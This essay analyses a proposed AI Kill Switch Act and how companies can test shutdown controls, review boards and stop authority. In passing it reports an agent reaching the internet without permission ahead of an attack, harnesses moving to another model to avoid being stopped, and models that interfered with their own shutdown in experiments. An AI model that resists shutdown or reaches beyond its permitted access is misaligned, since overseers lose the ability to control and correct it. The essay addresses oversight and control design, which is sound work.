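Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, partly because he thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The evidence is mixed. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 about a day after Amazon warned officials, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. An order that fast could have helped in July if DHS had known whom to send it to, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

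Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and stop competing to be safer. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win customers who need reliable systems. Beall's argument holds only if customers can tell which shutdown controls are reliable. Thierer's concern is therefore well founded if a law requires companies to have a switch but not to test it, because every company could make the same claim about its switch. His concern is weaker if the law makes test results public, because companies could then compete on them.

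Reason compares AI with commercial drones, which it says the United States held back with years of approvals while China came to dominate the market. The comparison fits poorly because the AI Kill Switch Act would not make companies get approval before releasing a model. Thierer's point that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems is harder to answer, since a US shutdown order would do little about a dangerous model on servers in China.

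The danger of misuse is more serious. Thierer calls a government kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises concerns about free speech. Congress considered a similar power over the internet in 2010, but supporters abandoned the idea partly because it would have concentrated control and created a single point of failure. The AI bill leaves each switch with the company that built it, which reduces the risk of a single point of failure, but a hostile administration could still order a company to cut off its users.

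The sponsors' best reply is that the government has already shown it can stop a model without such a law. Lieu's office describes the June directive as an awkward use of export law. Under the bill, an order would have to be proportionate, DHS would have to explain it to Congress, and the company could appeal to a federal court. These safeguards would improve on the unpublished directive. But the bill would not repeal export controls, so officials who wanted to avoid its safeguards could use those controls again. An appeal might also come too late to help the company, because an order stays in force while DHS reconsiders it, and a company that took the full 48 hours to object could wait another five days for an answer.

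Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down. However, the bill as introduced does not guarantee that a shutdown will work.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the blog Bureau of AI, makes a similar complaint about the California and federal proposals. The sponsors answer with a graduated response, which starts with milder measures and matches the action to the danger. California's proposal would likewise require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. These rules would limit the damage from a mistaken order, but they don't specify when an official should issue an order.

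Lawmakers could make it easier to decide when to stop an AI system by adding triggers that people can observe before anyone is hurt, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. This would not always justify a full shutdown, but the law could require the company to pause the agent and report the event within hours. A team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

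## Which tests carry over to AI deployment

California officials want AI developers to test their shutdown controls periodically, and other industries have already tried most of the obvious tests. The table shows which steps of a stop each test covers: noticing a hazard (1), deciding to stop (2), sending the order (3), making it take effect everywhere (4) and keeping the system stopped (5).

| Test | What it exercises | Steps reached | What it missed or could miss | Use for AI |
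|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual trip test, Salem | Both opening devices on a breaker together | 3–4 | A stuck device that the other one masks | Good, if each way of stopping has its own test |
| Pre-launch checks, Starship | Detection and command, with the charges simulated | 1–3 | A rocket that stayed whole after the charges fired | Limited, because most AI systems allow a full stop |
| Everyday cord pulls, Toyota | Workers' readiness to report small faults | 1–4, on a small scale | Ambiguous hazards like the one at Macondo | Fair, as a sign that staff speak up |
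| Stopping boundary, clinical trials | A rule fixed in advance and applied to incoming results | 1–2 | Deaths that clinics had not yet reported | Good where someone can count harm against a comparison group |
| Repeated use of a switch, Cloudflare | The switch on familiar targets | 3–4 | A kind of rule that nobody had tried it on | Good, with a list of every target |
| Ordinary service and small outages, Waymo | Remote help at normal volume | 1–2 | A surge that overwhelmed the operators | Good, if the test copies the surge |
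| Replay of old records, OpenAI | A monitor's recognition of a known attack | 1 | The human response, and false alarms | Good for monitors only |
| Government order, Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawal from every public route | 3–5 | Whether the company would notice a hazard and act unprompted | Strong evidence, but the company can't schedule it |
| Seeded case | Reviewers' judgment of a case known to be bad | 1–2 | Everything after the decision | Good, with precautions |

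Tests of judgment and tests of machinery usually leave out the step between them, when the decision to stop a system has to reach someone who can carry it out. A company could pass both kinds of test and still fail to stop a system because the person who decides at 3 a.m. can't reach the engineer who has the password. Some drills should therefore begin with a planted warning and continue until the system is off.

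AI companies have an advantage over rocket makers and nuclear plant operators because switching off a model doesn't destroy it or wear it out. A developer can therefore practise a complete stop as often as its customers will tolerate the interruption.

### Where AI differs

A developer may not control every machine that runs its model. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, it needed Amazon's help to close one route. Data centres also have backup systems to preserve work during an outage, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out. Those backups might restart a model that somebody has deliberately stopped, so a drill should continue long enough to see whether they do.

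Work can also continue after a model has stopped. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make. The article cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models.

An agent can also keep running after its model is shut off. It consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. The Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* quotes Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, who says a harness that loses access to one company's model could switch to another's. He argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping such an agent. That may be true of an agent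 hidden on strangers' computers, but a company should know where its own agents' harnesses are and can include them in a drill.

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall those copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) calls restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable". The developer can stop the model only before publishing it, so most of the testing effort should go into the review before release.

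Models also change faster than test evidence builds up. A company that drills monthly and replaces its model every two months gets two drills per version, and two clean drills can't rule out failure rates of up to 78%. But if the switch blocks requests before they reach the model, it should work the same way for every version, so drills on earlier versions still count.

Evidence about noticing and deciding goes out of date sooner. A monitor designed around one model's misbehaviour may miss a new model's. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a model can become more dangerous after release without being replaced. In one of their scenarios, a company raises users' hourly request limit, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time.

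Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). This is another reason to keep the switch out of the model's reach.

Finally, a stop can harm customers who depend on the model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to rely on the same few models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallback options in advance. A hospital and its supplier, for example, should practise switching to the fallback and record both how long the shutdown takes and how long the hospital has no working system.

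### A target and an owner for every drill

The instruction "test the kill switch" is too vague to give a pass or fail result. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a kill switch can act at many levels, from the chips that run a model to the networks and software through which the model acts. At each level, an *intervention owner*, who may not be the developer, has technical control of the switch. The action can also be narrow or broad within a level. For example, it could disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre.

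According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone ordering a shutdown may need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A drill plan can answer the same questions in advance. For a model that its developer also sells through a cloud company, it might include these entries:

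| Target | Who can act | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's account | The developer | That customer's requests fail and everyone else's still work |
| The model on the developer's own service | The developer | Every region refuses requests |
| The model on the cloud company's service | The cloud company | An outside check confirms that requests fail |
| An agent inside a customer's software | The customer or the software's vendor | The agent stops and none of its earlier instructions is still running |
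| An agent that has reached another company's servers | The owner of those servers | The developer reaches the right person, who cuts the connection |

The last two are the hardest to practise because the developer depends on someone else. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI that is part of business software. Either could do it, but they need to agree on which before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers establish in contracts their right to restrict a model.

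A missing legal power may be a more common obstacle than a missing switch. *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, found no usable stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, or nearly two thirds of all the incidents, the missing element was legal rather than technical, although that share depends on what Perez counted as a usable stop. A company can check for this problem cheaply by having a lawyer attend a drill and ask, at each step, who has the right to give the order.

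Some of the targets require less than a full shutdown. *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, was an early source for this graduated approach, which the AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors now favour. It lists five kinds of response: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. Each needs its own drill, because a company that can withdraw a model from everyone may be unable to cut off one group of users, as Anthropic found in June.

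### What covert tests found at airports

Drills mostly test the later steps of a stop. The best-known precedent for testing the earlier steps, noticing a problem and deciding to act, is the covert test of an airport checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, CNN report carried by WTVR, 2015). In one test, an investigator set off the metal detector, but the screeners who then checked him missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

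Screeners almost never meet a real bomb, so their daily work could not have revealed such a high failure rate. The official results are classified. In testimony that apparently describes the same tests, the inspector general whose office ran them called the results "disappointing and troubling" (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). His auditors had no special training, which suggests that the tests were not unusually difficult. They tested the whole checkpoint and found failures in equipment, procedures and human performance.

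Screening is also difficult because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a mock baggage-screening task, volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one or two in a hundred did (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*).

Experts show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so the rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole difference. But the radiologists probably had more reason to be careful in the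 clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

An AI review board reads and discusses reports rather than searching images, so these experiments can't show how much rarity affects its judgment. Still, members who have approved 40 systems in a row may well expect the next one to be acceptable.

Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted 50 targets in a search task and told participants after each one where it was. Participants then found more of the real targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, they improved more at finding the kind that was planted more often. Planting privacy faults in a board's work may therefore do little to help it notice a model that deceives its users.

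Two other findings suggest caution about inserting known cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases detected no more cancers than having two people screen each scan. A board that only wants to make better decisions might gain as much from a second independent review, but it would still need known cases to learn how many bad systems it misses.

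### How to seed AI reviews fairly

A bad AI proposal for a test is harder to create than a fake bomb, because reasonable people may disagree about whether the board should stop it. The tester should write down in advance which rule the proposal breaks. Two or three outside specialists should then judge it independently, and the tester should discard it unless they agree that it is unacceptable.

Real cases are the best starting material. Some of the scans Evans and colleagues used showed cancers that an earlier reader had missed. Someone testing AI governance could disguise the review documents for a system that its developer later withdrew, such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. An invented proposal with an obvious fault on the first page would be too easy a test.

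It is also hard to keep the test secret. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* discusses a government report on covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening. Screeners performed much better when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors ran them. TSA officials thought the local results were probably too favourable, and some airports struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

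Members of an AI review board may know every product team, so a test proposal from an unfamiliar team would stand out. The tester could instead ask a real team to submit a real proposal with one altered test result, and somebody outside the company could choose the alteration and the date. At the end of the programme, the members should guess which proposals were altered. If they can reliably tell, the company should not use their score as evidence of how they handle real cases.

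Board members should agree to the programme without knowing which cases are seeded, as the radiologists did. Evans and colleagues did not reveal that a case was seeded unless a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. The tester must also be able to cancel the launch if the board approves a seeded case, so that the test never puts a bad AI system in front of customers.

The tester should include some acceptable proposals as well, because a board that rejected everything would catch every bad one. In the clinic, the radiologists flagged 20% of the normal scans as abnormal. An AI review board that wrongly flagged acceptable proposals at a similar rate would delay many good systems.

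Altering a line in the board's papers tests only the board. The tester could instead give the company's evaluation team a model with a hidden fault, which would also test whether the team finds the fault and reports it to the board. That would be closer to Roth's test, which covered the whole checkpoint.

Someone then has to follow up on the results. According to Zenko, TSA headquarters did not require local security directors to carry out the recommendations from its covert tests, and did not track whether they did. A board's report should list each missed case, the change that followed and the result of a retest.

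### Who should hold stop authority

A board may recognise a bad system and still approve it because someone more powerful wants it launched. *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the head of AI and data governance at the software company Adobe, argues that ethics officers and responsible AI teams can usually advise on a model but not stop it. The decision often belongs to someone whose main job is shipping products. Adobe instead gives every AI system a named owner and lets staff escalate problems to a central steering committee, which reports to the trust and security organisation rather than the product team.

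Other sources describe similar confusion about who can stop a system. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) says that few banks can answer that question. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026) says the same of US federal agencies.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article cites no survey for its claims about most companies and does not report how often Adobe's committee has stopped anything. But its argument about incentives is sound. If a needless delay costs a company $1 million and a harmful launch costs it $50 million, the company should delay whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. A product manager who bears the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the cost of the harm would delay only if the chance exceeded about 17%.

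The main objection to letting people outside the product team stop a system is that they know too little to make the decision. Clinical trial committees face the same difficulty. Outsiders may also stop too many systems if they are blamed for disasters but get no credit for useful products.

Roth's experience is a partial answer to the objection. His auditors found serious failures without specialist training, which he credited to their "unfettered access" to information. He also criticised a Justice Department opinion that, in his view, let the organisations under audit decide what to disclose. But judging whether a strange test result makes a model dangerous is much harder than seeing that a fake bomb has passed a checkpoint, and it requires expertise that access to records doesn't provide.

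A company can separate the power to pause a system from the power to restart it. Engineers who work on the system are likely to see trouble first, so they should be able to pause it without permission. A body outside the product team should then hear from the engineers and decide when to restart. US offshore rules divide the two decisions in a similar way. The outside body would have to be available within hours to keep needless pauses short, and the company should count those pauses to see whether people are pausing the system too often.

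### A year's programme for one board

Suppose an AI review board considers 40 real systems in a year and approves them all. Under the assumptions in the first section, a sound board has about a 20% chance of approving all 40, so the record is weak evidence of whether this board is sound. In the same year, an outside tester adds 20 seeded cases, and the company runs a shutdown drill every month.

Each drill uses a small copy of the company's main product, installed on every route customers use to reach the real one. A drill passes only if all the routes refuse requests within 15 minutes and stay closed until an authorised person approves a restart. The company sets these conditions in advance and counts every drill it starts, so that nobody can dismiss a failed drill as practice. Eight of the twelve drills begin with an order to stop. The other four begin with a planted complaint, sometimes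 at night, and the staff on duty must recognise the problem and decide what to do.

The board stops 17 of the 20 seeded cases, and all 12 drills are clean. It may then claim that it caught 85% of the seeded cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. If the members couldn't tell which cases were seeded, it may also claim that it is not a rubber stamp, because a board that caught only half of such cases would have a 0.13% chance of stopping 17 or more.

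The company may claim that its shutdown procedure had no failures in 12 drills, which rules out a failure rate above 22% at 95% confidence. If it never needed to stop a real system, it should report, in the auditors' phrase, that the control "did not operate" outside the drills.

The board cannot claim that all 40 approved systems were acceptable. If 5% of proposals are bad and the board catches 85% of those, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the 40 should have been stopped. If the true catch rate is 62%, the chance is 55%.

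The board also cannot claim that it would catch 85% of bad systems if the seeding ended. A third of the year's cases were seeded (20 of 60), so the members saw bad proposals unusually often. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of the total. If the board's miss rate rose in the same proportion as the radiologists' did when cancers were rare, the board would miss about 38% of bad cases instead of 15%.

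Spreading the 20 cases over several years would give a better estimate of normal performance, but the board's members and the systems they review would probably change before the results were complete. It may be better to continue seeding at the same rate, which would add 20 reviews a year. The score would reflect the board's normal working conditions, though only for faults similar to the seeded ones.

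The 22% limit applies only to the steps after somebody has ordered a stop. If four drills that start with a planted complaint all succeed, the failure rate for the whole process could still be as high as 53%. Because the drills use a small copy, they also don't show whether the board would withdraw a profitable product that thousands of customers were using.

The board should look closely at the three seeded cases it missed. Suppose all three involved chatbots that encouraged users to depend on them, and the tester had planted no others of that kind. The board would then have missed every case of that fault while catching the other 17. Its next training should cover that fault, and the next round should include more examples of it.

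Some changes make the year's evidence out of date:

| Change | Evidence it voids | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new chair or several new members | The seeded-case score | Run a new set of seeded cases |
| A new kind of system, such as agents after chatbots | The score as a guide to that kind of system | Seed cases of the new kind |
| An end to seeding | The score as a guide to current performance | Resume seeding |
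| A new cloud company or other route to customers | The claim that a stop reaches every copy | Run a drill that includes the new route |
| New login systems, permissions or emergency contacts | The shutdown drills | Run a full drill immediately, then continue monthly |
| Many more customers or agents | Drills at the old scale | Simulate a surge at the new scale |
| A new version of the model | Tests of the monitor, and the drills if the switch depends on the model | Retest the monitor and run a drill |
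| Publication of the weights | The claim that the company can withdraw the model | No test can restore this claim |

Running another 12 drills after each change to the login system would take a year, but even the first is useful. Under the right conditions, it would expose any fault that occurs every time, like Cloudflare's. Intermittent faults need more drills. The company should report how many clean drills it has run since the last change, because earlier drills tested the switch as it was before that change.
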